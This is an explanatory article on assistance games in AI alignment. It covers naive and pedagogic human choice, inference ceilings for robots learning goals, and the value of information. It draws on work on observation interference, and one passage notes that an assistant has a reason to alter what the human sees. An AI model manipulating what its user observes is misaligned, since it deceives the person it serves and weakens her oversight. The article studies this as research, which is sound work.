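# Naive human choice in assistance games and the value of information

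## Assistance games and the human who simply picks her favourite

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to learn the goal, mostly by watching what she does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, use these games to work out how a helpful machine should behave while it is unsure what would help.

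One common assumption in assistance games is that the person is naive, meaning that she takes whichever option she likes best at the moment without considering what her choice reveals. This assumption affects the value of information, which is the expected reward with a piece of information minus the expected reward without it. For a single person who decides well, that value is never negative, because she can always ignore what she has learned. But it can be negative when a naive person has an assistant, and an accurate view of her options can leave the two of them worse off than a false one.

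In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, described a household robot that watches a woman get up, wash her face and fetch a coffee. If the robot simply adopted her goals as its own, it would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it tries to maximize her reward instead, so the next day it makes the coffee while she washes her face.

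### The parts of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version of the assistance game that later papers build on. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what rewards she is pursuing. The paper makes this cooperative by putting the learner in the same game as the person it learns from.

The world is in some state s, which in the kitchen includes what is in the cupboard and whether the pot is hot. At each step the human takes an action a and the robot takes an action b, and together these determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players then receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the human's preferences, such as how much she prefers strong coffee to weak. It stays the same throughout the game, and only she sees it. The robot starts with a probability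 distribution over the possible values of θ, and she knows that distribution too. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

A policy specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of what the player has seen and done. Only the woman's policy can use θ, so the robot can suit her taste only as far as its initial beliefs and later observations allow. Both players receive the same reward, and the robot earns more of it once it knows what she wants, so the robot has a reason to learn and the woman has a reason to teach without being instructed to.

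The idea of a helper that must discover a hidden goal is older than assistance games. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and every action a person takes, but not her goal, such as the dish she is cooking or the folder she is trying to reach on her computer. In the folder example, the assistant guesses which folder she wants and offers shortcuts. The model treats the person as part of the environment. Her behaviour depends on the current state and her goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". She cannot respond to what the assistant believes, so she has no way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled her as a player who makes her own decisions, because this gives her an incentive to teach.

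In their game both players see the whole state of the world. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), defined a version in which the players may see less, but did not explore its consequences. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues explored them in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025). A partially observable assistance game, or POAG, has all the parts above and two more: a set of observations that each player might receive, and a probability distribution over those observations, given the new state and both actions. For example, the woman may see the label on the tin but not the beans, while the assistant has a sensor that she lacks. Because the observations depend partly on the assistant's action, the assistant can now affect what she sees as well as what happens to her.

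*AssistanceZero* (2025) recommends assistance games for training AI assistants, arguing that an assistant should complement its user's actions rather than merely predict or replace them, as autocomplete tools do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, apply the framework to a person and a robot building a structure out of blocks.

### Best responses and optimal pairs

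Write V(π, σ) for the total discounted reward that the two can expect when she follows policy π and the assistant follows policy σ. Her policy is a best response to σ if nothing else she could do would earn more against it:

V(π, σ) ≥ V(π′, σ) for every other human policy π′.

The assistant's best response to her is the same with the roles exchanged. An optimal policy pair has to meet a stiffer test:

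V(π, σ) ≥ V(π′, σ′) for every π′ and every σ′.

A pair of plans is optimal if the players couldn't do better even by both changing their plans at once. The plans in an optimal pair are always best responses to each other, but the converse doesn't always hold. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town and both go to wait at the station, though both would have preferred to meet at the café. Neither gains by going to the café alone, so their plans are best responses to each other, but the pair isn't optimal because both would be better off if they both went to the café.

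An optimal pair is best treated as a benchmark for what a human and her assistant could achieve if they agreed on everything before she learned her own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of such an agreement. Computing the pair is also hard. In the fully observed game, only θ is hidden, and the problem reduces to planning for a single decision maker who tracks the state and a belief about θ. That reduction fails in general under partial observation, where finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard, so no method can solve every such game in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

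In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. The human sees the state of the world, and the assistant sees only her actions. Their algorithms let the pair approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. They proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is computationally intractable.

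### Why a good player may pass over her favourite

An optimal human does not always take what she likes best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a game about office supplies. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and before the game starts every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

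Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Two staples give her 1.02 and one of each gives her 1.00, so if she looks only at her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below one half, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

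The same calculation gives the range of θ in which she should make one of each. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The second is better once θ exceeds 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it stops being better above 51/92, about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the same range for the optimal equilibrium. A human who looked only at her own turn would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. The average benefit over all values of θ is small, with the pair's expected total rising from 69 to roughly 69.3. Anyone who is close to indifferent gains much more than that, and everyone else behaves as before.

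The same pattern appeared in a larger simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, then the robot starts from a random square and moves by itself. A simulated human who maximised her own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A human who took account of the robot's learning toured the good areas, which gave the robot a better estimate of what she valued. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the touring human did better on every measure in the experiment.

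### Acting naively

The naive human never makes that sacrifice. Emmons and colleagues define her by how she chooses and how she interprets what she sees.

Under the paper's Definition 3.7, a human policy acts naively if the human takes an action that maximises her immediate reward whenever she faces a choice that does not affect how the state changes.

The condition about the state holds when her choice of action does not affect the probabilities of the next state. This must be true for every state she might be in, given her observations so far, and for every action the assistant might take. Her choice may still affect what the assistant observes, so under this condition it can influence later events only through information.

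"Immediate reward" means the expected value of R(s, a, b; θ) for the present step alone. The assistant may be acting at the same moment, so the human needs some belief about b. Her action has to be the best one under that belief, even if the belief is wrong. If several actions tie, she may take any of them.

The definition does not restrict her choices outside that condition. She can descale the coffee machine this evening, even though she dislikes doing it, so that it makes better coffee tomorrow. Descaling changes the state of the world, and she is free to plan for that. But she will not drink tea today, when she would rather have coffee, just so that the robot learns she would like tea on Sundays.

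Taken literally, Definition 3.7 can apply or not depending on how the modeller describes the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the stock of paperclips and staples as part of the state. Every choice the human makes alters that stock, so the definition never applies to their game, even though the stock has no bearing on any later reward. If the stock is left out of the state, the definition applies to the same human with the same rewards. Under the literal wording, the human also cannot give up a small reward to look something up if looking changes only what she knows. Neither problem matters in a game built to study signals to the assistant, but both would matter to anyone who wanted to apply the definition to a real kitchen, where almost every choice changes something.

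### Observing naively

Under Definition 3.6, a human policy observes naively if it is a best response to some assistant policy that never interferes with the human's observations. An assistant interferes when it gives her a less informative signal even though an otherwise equivalent action would have given her a more informative one. A naive observer therefore acts on what she sees as though her assistant never interferes, whether or not it does.

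Emmons and colleagues illustrate naive choice with a thermometer. When it reads 37 degrees, a naive observer assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and decides accordingly. She does not consider whether her assistant has set the display to 37 to tell her something.

A person can observe naively without acting naively, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the thermometer hangs outside the window, the assistant can overwrite its reading, and the woman is choosing between iced tea and hot tea. She might observe naively by taking a reading of 37 at face value, but still ask for hot tea, which she does not want in such heat, because she hopes the assistant will learn that she generally likes her drinks hot. Her choice is then not naive. In the reverse case, she knows that the assistant displays 37 whenever the ice has run out, reads the number as that message, and orders whichever available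 drink she prefers.

Observing naively requires the human to play a best response, so she may be shrewd in every other way, provided she trusts what she observes. Acting naively instead limits her to a one-step calculation, with no best response involved, however much she knows about the assistant.

### Other humans, other names

Naivety is different from making mistakes. A human who errs sometimes accidentally takes an option that she likes less. Modellers usually describe her as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she picks better options more often but not always. The naive human of Definition 3.7 never makes such mistakes. A person can also err without being naive, for example if she thinks hard about what her assistant will learn from her and then presses the wrong button.

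The naive human can still plan years ahead for how her actions will affect the world. For example, she can look after the coffee machine so that it doesn't clog up. She ignores only the future gains that would come from the assistant knowing her better.

Unlike the human who simply picks her favourite, a pedagogic human chooses partly to inform the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person showing a robot the way to a goal. The robot knows that pavement is fine to walk on but doesn't know whether grass is. If grass is fine and both routes are equally good, their "literal" human takes either route with equal probability, while their pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is fine.

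She gives up no reward by crossing the grass here. The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac works in a similar way. The next block has to go at the side for one of two target shapes, but can go at the side or on top for the other. A pedagogic human who wants the second shape puts the block on top, so that a block at the side can signal the first. She sacrifices no reward, because both positions suit her shape. Definition 3.7 would allow such signals in a choice that left the state unchanged, because it allows any way of breaking a tie. It excludes giving up reward in order to inform. The everyday notion of a naive human is narrower, because she gives no thought to what her pick reveals and so has no reason to break ties one way or the other.

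Several papers use a human of this general sort, under different names and with different small print.

| Source | Name | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | expert demonstrator | Maximises reward on her own turn, as if there were no robot |
| Milli and Dragan | literal human | Prefers demonstrations with higher reward, but with random error |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | solipsistic human | Plans her whole future as if she worked alone, with random error |
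| Emmons and colleagues | human who acts naively | Maximises immediate reward without error, wherever her choice leaves the state unchanged |

All four humans ignore what their choices teach the assistant. They differ in how far ahead they look and whether they make mistakes, so a result proved for one does not automatically hold for another. The person in Fern and colleagues' model resembles them more loosely. She also takes no account of the assistant's beliefs, but she need not be good at getting what she wants.

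### Why modellers assume her

One reason to assume that the human simply picks her favourite is convenience. If she follows a fixed rule for choosing, the assistant can treat her as part of the environment and solve an ordinary planning problem under uncertainty. A strategic human introduces a regress, because her best choice depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how she chooses.

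Emmons and colleagues have a more principled reason for requiring the human to act naively, which is that optimal policy pairs can include behaviour nobody would expect of a person. Suppose the robot offers two cups of coffee, a dark roast on the left and a light roast on the right, and will later have to choose between fish and pasta for dinner. An optimal pair might have the human take the left cup if she wants fish and the right cup if she wants pasta, whichever coffee she prefers. This works well as long as dinner matters more than the roast, but she and the robot must have agreed on the code beforehand, and she must be willing to let it override her taste in coffee. Emmons and colleagues call such a strategy implausible, and the requirement rules it out. A naive human takes the coffee she likes, so the robot can interpret her choice without an agreed code.

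In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell stressed the opposite tendency, that people who know a robot is watching will often act differently to be more informative. He considers this central to how people will communicate their goals to advanced systems. He and his colleagues had already advised designers to expect this behaviour from experienced users.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a choice can inform a robot in more than one way. The coffee code is arbitrary and will mislead a robot that has not learned it. The woman who makes one staple and one paperclip at θ = 0.49 needs no code. Her choice suggests that she hardly minds which she gets, which is very nearly true, and a robot that takes her for a naive chooser responds exactly as she hopes. She only has to foresee that response and think it worth losing 0.02. In a version of the game where the stock is not part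 of the state, acting naively rules out this mild exaggeration as well as the code. The argument from secret codes is a good reason to doubt that people would order dinner by choosing a cup. A modeller who also wants to rule out the woman's choice of one staple and one paperclip has to argue that people do not think that far ahead, or do not bother to.

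## What a naive choice tells the assistant

A naive human gives no thought to informing her assistant, but her choices still reveal something about what she wants. Suppose she chooses a dark roast over a light one. An assistant that knows she always takes her favourite can rule out only the preferences under which she would have chosen the light roast. She may love coffee or merely tolerate it, and she may like tea better than either roast.

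Any menu sorts her possible preferences into groups in this way, one for each option, and the assistant learns from her choice which group her actual preferences are in. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, express the groups as inequalities. If she picks one of k options and makes no mistakes, the assistant learns that she values that option at least as much as each of the other k − 1.

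*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret many other kinds of behaviour as a choice from a menu. When a person switches a robot off, she could have left it running, so the robot learns that she prefers it standing still to whatever it was about to do. The paper also describes a person who compares two routes to a goal and picks the one that avoids a rug. The robot learns that she wants it to keep off the rug, but not how much she wants it to reach the goal, because both routes end there. If she had demonstrated a route instead, her menu would have included routes that never reach the goal, and the robot would have learned that she cares about getting there.

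The assistant combines her choice with its earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule. Write M for the menu and c for her choice:

P(θ | c, M) = P(c | θ, M) × P(θ) / P(c | M)

Here P(c | θ, M) is the probability that a person with preferences θ would pick c. For a naive human with a single favourite, it is 1 if c is that favourite and 0 otherwise. The assistant therefore rules out every θ with a different favourite and scales up the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, keeping their ratios the same. A Boltzmann-rational human's choice shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out, but over many rounds the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. A naive human who never errs makes the same choice from the same menu every time, so the assistant learns nothing new from that menu after the first round.

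In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what even unlimited data cannot reveal about a reward function. They group together all the reward functions that would produce identical data and call the result an invariance partition. One source of data is strictly more informative than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and at least one more. By this test, a longer menu is not always more informative. If the assistant adds tea to the two roasts, it can learn whether she likes tea best, but if she does, it no longer learns which roast she prefers. Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function in a group leads to the same decision. For example, an assistant that will only ever buy tea does not need to know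 which roast she prefers.

All of this assumes the assistant knows which options the human had. If the tea tin was empty but the assistant thinks she could have had tea, it will wrongly conclude from her choice of coffee that she prefers coffee to tea. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes by comparing the options the robot assumes with those the human actually had.

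### What the choice is worth

The assistant needs to know her preferences only because it will later act on them. As a piece of information, her choice is worth the expected reward that it adds to those later actions:

value of the choice = Σ P(c | M) × max E[R(a; θ) | c] − max E[R(a; θ)]

The sum runs over the options on the menu, and each maximum runs over the assistant's later actions a. This quantity is the expected value of information, which Viappiani and Boutilier use to decide which question to ask a user. It is never negative as long as the assistant correctly models how the human chooses.

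Suppose the assistant will later order her a drink at a café that serves one kind of coffee and one kind of tea. The drink she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she prefers coffee to tea, and that her taste in roasts is unrelated to this preference. If it learns nothing more, it will order coffee and expect a reward of 6.

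Before that, it watches her choose a drink at home. If her options are a dark roast and a light roast, the assistant learns which roast she likes, but it still orders coffee at the café and still expects 6, so her choice was worth nothing to it. If her options are coffee and tea, the assistant learns which she prefers, orders that and expects 10, so her choice was worth 4.

The choice between roasts becomes useful to the assistant if taste in roasts is correlated strongly enough with taste in drinks. Suppose 80 per cent of people who prefer coffee like a dark roast, against 30 per cent of those who prefer tea. She then takes the dark roast with probability 0.6, which raises the chance that she prefers coffee to 80 per cent. If she takes the light roast, that chance falls to 30 per cent and the assistant orders tea. The assistant's expected value is now 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6, which is 1.6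 more than without seeing her choice. If the percentages were 60 and 50 instead, her choice would still shift the assistant's belief, but the chance that she prefers coffee would never fall below one half. The assistant would order coffee whichever roast she took, so her choice would again be worth nothing.

The same formula gives the value of the naive human's choice in the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the robot learned nothing from her, it would make 50 staples and 50 paperclips, for a reward of 50. After seeing whether she makes two staples or two paperclips, it makes 90 of the same item and expects a reward of 67.5. Her choice is therefore worth 17.5 to the robot, only slightly less than an optimal human's choice, which is worth about 17.8. The naive human does so well because her decision and the robot's depend on the same comparison. In the café example,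 by contrast, a choice between roasts can depend on something irrelevant to the assistant's decision, and a naive human will not change her choice to make up for it. This gives the assistant a reason to alter what she sees, if it can.

### The inference ceiling

Ties make a naive choice even less informative. If two actions suit the human equally well, she may take either, so an assistant that sees her take one cannot tell whether she had an equally good alternative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worked out how much this limits what the assistant can learn.

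Suppose she has one of two possible goals, and that the action she takes is one of k equally good best actions under her true goal and one of m under the rival goal. A human who never errs and breaks ties at random takes it with probability 1/k if she has the true goal and 1/m if she has the rival. If the assistant's prior belief in the true goal is b, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

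This is below 1 unless the assistant was certain to begin with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling, the level that the assistant's belief approaches as it takes her to be more reliable. Equivalently, her action multiplies the odds on the true goal by m/k, so the assistant learns nothing if k and m are equal. With more than two goals, the assistant divides its prior belief in each goal that the action suits by the number of best actions under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

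In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. The human places the first block, and the robot learns nothing from it because both shapes need it. The robot puts the second block on top, which also fits both shapes. Each player now has one block left to place. The low shape needs both blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the score, and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

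She wants the low shape and puts her block at the side, which is her only good move, so k is 1. Someone who wanted the L could have put the block at the side or on top, so m is 2, and the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b).

If the robot started with b = 0.2, its belief in the low shape rises to 0.4/1.2, or one third. Putting its own block at the side earns the pair 2 if she wants the low shape and 0 if she wants the L, so the robot expects 2/3. Putting it on top reverses those payoffs, so the robot expects 4/3. It therefore puts the block on top and completes the L, and she gets 0 instead of 2 because she wanted the low shape. If the robot started with b = 0.4, its belief rises to 0.8/1.4, about 0.57. It then expects about 1.14 from the side and 0.86 from the top, so it builds the low shape she wants.

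The robot builds the low shape only if its belief in that shape exceeds one half. That belief can reach at most 2b/(1 + b), which equals one half when the prior b is 1/3. If the prior is lower, the human cannot stop the robot from building the L. If she places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape stays too low, and it puts its own block on top. If she places a block on top, which an error-free human who wanted the low shape would never do, the robot becomes convinced that she wants the L and adds the missing block at the side. Assuming that she is more reliable does not help, because the limit of 2b/(1 + b) already assumes that she makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that she cannot correct it in time.

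The limit applies to a single observation. If she could make several such choices before the robot had to act, each would double the odds on the low shape, from 1:4 at the start to 2:1 after three choices. The robot would eventually learn her preference, but in this game it has finished the L by then.

The ceiling also depends on how the robot thinks she breaks ties. If people who wanted an L nearly always placed the top block first, and the robot knew this, a first block at the side would be strong evidence for the low shape. A human could therefore act naively, as Emmons and colleagues define it, and still exceed the ceiling because the robot knew how she broke ties.

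### How a pedagogic human gets past the ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by reasoning through four imagined players, each of whom responds to the one before.

- H0 is the naive human, who works towards her goal as if she were alone.
- R1 is a robot that takes the human for H0. It updates its belief as in the example above, then picks its action with some random error.
- H2 is a pedagogic human. She works out how R1 would respond to each of her possible actions and picks the action with the best overall result.
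- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which takes the human for H2 and interprets her action accordingly.

This example uses the block game with b = 0.2 and a reliability parameter β of 1 for R1. If R1 sees a block at the side, it expects a payoff of 2/3 from placing its own block at the side and 4/3 from placing it on top, so it chooses the side with probability 0.34. If it sees a block on top, it is certain that the human wants the L, and it chooses the side with probability 0.88.

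H2 knows this, so if she wants the low shape, she expects 0.68 from putting her block at the side and −0.24 from putting it on top, and she chooses the side. If she wants the L, she expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top, so she chooses the top. H0 had no reason to prefer either position for the L, but H2 prefers the top because R1 will then be certain what to do next.

Each goal now has its own action. When R3 sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the low shape, even if it had thought this very unlikely. It then puts its own block at the side too. The pair earns the full 2 whichever shape she wants.

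This works perfectly only if she never errs. By the same formulas, if her own β is 5, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to about 0.71, which is enough for it to build the right thing. If her β is 2, that belief reaches only about 0.42 and R3 builds the L. R3 may also build the wrong thing if she is in fact naive, because an H0 who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time.

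The signal also depends on R1's errors. With a prior below 1/3, an R1 that never erred would finish the L whatever H2 did, so she would have no reason to prefer one position to the other and R3 would learn nothing. As R1 becomes more reliable, the difference between her two options shrinks exponentially, and she has to choose more and more precisely to act on it. Since R1 exists only in the other players' reasoning, the modeller can make it err sometimes. But a real person would send this signal only if she also imagined a robot that sometimes errs.

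### When the signal is free

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call games like this one, where signalling loses no reward, action-separable. In such a game, every goal must have best actions for H2 that no other goal shares, and any of those actions must let the pair get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They proved that H2 and R3 form an optimal policy pair in these games once both are perfectly reliable, so there is no need to model an H4 or an R5. Checking whether a game qualifies, and finding the signals if it does, takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player.

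Many games do not qualify. If there are more possible goals than human actions, some goals have to share an action. The office-supplies game fails because the human has only three actions, while θ can take any value between 0 and 1. She also gives up a little reward when she signals in that game.

### Earlier work on teaching through choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already measured what a human can gain by teaching a robot that assumes she is naive. In their grid experiment with the touring human, the robot played R1. It estimated the rewards from the path it saw, assuming that the path came from a near-optimal demonstrator. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, with each weight drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Both simulated humans were tested on the same sets of weights.

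The touring human followed a rule that traded reward against information. Write φ(τ) for the total of each feature along a path τ, and φ_θ for the totals that the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. She chose the path that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where η sets how much reward she will give up to show the robot a path typical of her preferences. The experimenters then compared the robot's estimate with the truth in three ways. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how differently a robot would behave under each. The touring human's lead on all three was far beyond chance, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. On the last two measures, her lead was larger with 3 features than with 10. No people took part, and she had a rule designed for the very method of inference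 that the robot used. The experiment therefore shows that teaching can pay, but it is no evidence that people would do it.

A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected her to be. The robot's loss was smallest at an intermediate setting. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her path. When it expected near-perfect behaviour, many different preferences led to the same best path, so she had no way to show which were hers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac later described this obstacle as a ceiling.

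The robot in these experiments did not know that it was being taught. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets both sides adapt. The human picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, which includes the benefit of a better-informed robot. The robot uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule to interpret her action. Because the action's value and its correct interpretation depend on each other, the paper solves for a fixed point at which the two are consistent, working backwards from the last step of the game. It calls this solution a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

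In one scenario from a simulated cooking task, the human wants tomato soup, but the robot believes she wants a salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally doesn't work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot infers that a human who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. She does the same thing in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the robot's interpretation.

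With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| Human's reliability | Naive human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

Even a naive human who never errs gets the wrong meal in 29 per cent of games. At β = 1, she chooses so erratically that neither method does much better than a random guess. In both columns the robot has the right model of its human, so the figures show how well each kind of pair can do when neither is mistaken about the other.

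Solving such games was slow because a planner had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each recipe, together with every robot action. With 4 actions for each player and 2 recipes, there are 64 combinations at every step, and with 10 recipes there are more than 4 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to search over only the robot's 4 actions. The human knows both the state of the world and her own goal, so once the planner has fixed the robot's response to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each recipe directly. In the larger games that this method could solve, the human sometimes took an action that was worse in itself but a better signal of her goal, and the robot got more reward for her by interpreting it as a signal.

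The method in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* does not guarantee that every goal gets its own signal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) raises this objection to methods of this kind. In the block game, action-separability prevents two goals from sharing a signal.

There can also be more than one equilibrium, as Fisac and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a human can press a blue button or a red button to ask for a blue object or a red one. Using each button to ask for the object of the same color works, but so does the reverse, provided both players expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem in the block game by starting from the naive human. A block at the side comes to mean the low shape because a naive human who wanted the low shape would have put it there. This doesn't work with the two buttons, because pressing either one does nothing for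 a human who ignores the robot. H0 therefore presses at random, R1 learns nothing, and H2 has no reason to prefer one button to the other.

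## Why extra information does no harm when the human plays optimally

The human, like the assistant, learns during an assistance game. She reads labels, logs and thermometers, and the assistant can often change what they show. If she plays optimally, the pair can do as well as possible without the assistant ever keeping her less informed, provided "less informed" is defined carefully. The argument extends a much older one about a person deciding alone.

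### One person and a free signal

Suppose a woman must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world s. The most she can expect is max E[R(a, s)], where the maximum runs over her actions. Now suppose she first sees a signal x, at no cost. She can choose the best action for each x, so before the signal arrives she expects

E[ max E[R(a, s) | x] ],

where the outer average runs over the possible signals.

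Let a* be the action she would have chosen without the signal. She can still choose it after seeing x, so for every x

max E[R(a, s) | x] ≥ E[R(a*, s) | x].

Averaging both sides over x turns the right-hand side into E[R(a*, s)], her expected reward without the signal. The signal therefore can't lower her expected reward, and raises it if there is some chance that x will make another action strictly better than a*.

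In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational person would always rather collect free evidence than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in print in 1931.

For example, a tin holds coffee beans that are equally likely to be fresh or stale. Coffee is worth 10 to the woman if the beans are fresh and 0 if they are stale, and tea is worth 6. Without more information, coffee is worth 5 on average, so she makes tea. If she can check a date stamp, she makes coffee when the beans are fresh and tea when they are stale, which is worth 8 on average, so the stamp is worth 2 to her.

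### Garbling

Now suppose she can't see the stamp, but a flatmate reads it out to her and gets it wrong one time in five, at random. When he says "fresh", the beans are fresh with probability 0.8, so coffee is worth 8 and she makes it. When he says "stale", coffee is worth only 2 and she makes tea. She expects 7, which is 1 less than with the stamp. If he were wrong two times in five, coffee would be worth 6 when he said "fresh", the same as tea, so his report would be worth nothing.

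His report is a garbling of the stamp. A garbling is a signal made from another signal by adding noise or dropping detail. For example, a thermometer that shows only "warm" or "cold" is a garbling of one that shows degrees.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one signal more informative than another if, for every possible decision, a person can achieve with the first any expected loss she can achieve with the second. In the version of his theorem that Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) give for finite problems in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, one signal is at least as good as another in every one-person decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

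Half of the theorem is easy to see. A woman who can read the stamp can randomly substitute a wrong reading one time in five, then act as she would have on her flatmate's word. She would do exactly as well as by relying on him, so the stamp can't be worth less than his report. The proofs about assistance games use the same trick.

The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if the second signal is not a garbling of the first, she does better with the second in at least one decision. Many pairs of signals therefore can't be ranked. She can learn whether the beans are fresh from the date stamp and what roast they are from a label, but she can't produce either signal from the other, and which one is worth more depends on what she has to decide.

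### When somebody else reacts

The proof for one person assumes that nothing else changes because she has looked. That assumption can fail when other people are involved. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of two firms that sell the same product. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their output at the same moment, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first produces 6 and the second produces 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second firm would do better if it could commit to producing 4 whatever it saw. But once the first firm has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the second only 8, so the first firm has no reason to believe that it will.

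Information can make every player worse off. In a card game from *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, one player guesses the colour of a card aloud, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best by naming the opposite of the first player's guess, and each expects $3. When both know the colour, both name it and each gets $2.

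Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied how an outsider could exploit such effects. Their "maven" knows something relevant to a game she does not play in, and she can influence the players by choosing what to tell them. The paper measured her power by the set of outcomes she could make the game's only equilibrium.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that examples like the two firms compare equilibria of two different games. The second firm loses because the first firm knows that the second will look. Neyman embedded both situations in one larger game and proved that a player can't be worse off if she alone receives better information. The harm therefore comes from other players knowing about her information, and the result doesn't help a firm whose rival does know.

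Conflict of interest alone does not make information harmful. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved that more information can't hurt the player who gets it. She can garble it and play her old strategy, which guarantees her as much as before whatever her opponent does. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, add that the players must also start from common beliefs. If the game is even slightly non-zero-sum, or the players' initial beliefs differ even slightly, a player can prefer not to know.

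People seem to understand this. In laboratory experiments reported in *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025), pairs of participants were about to play one of two games. Each could find out for free which game it was, and the other player learned whether they had chosen to. Participants sometimes turned the information down, recognising that this could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their choices fitted the predictions of rational play.

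### Players who share a reward

A human and her assistant have no conflict of interest, because any reaction that lowers her reward also lowers the assistant's. Suppose both choose once, at the same time, after each has seen a signal. If each now gets a richer signal, each can privately garble it to reproduce the old signal and follow the old strategy. Every pair of strategies they had before is still available, so the highest reward they can reach can't have fallen.

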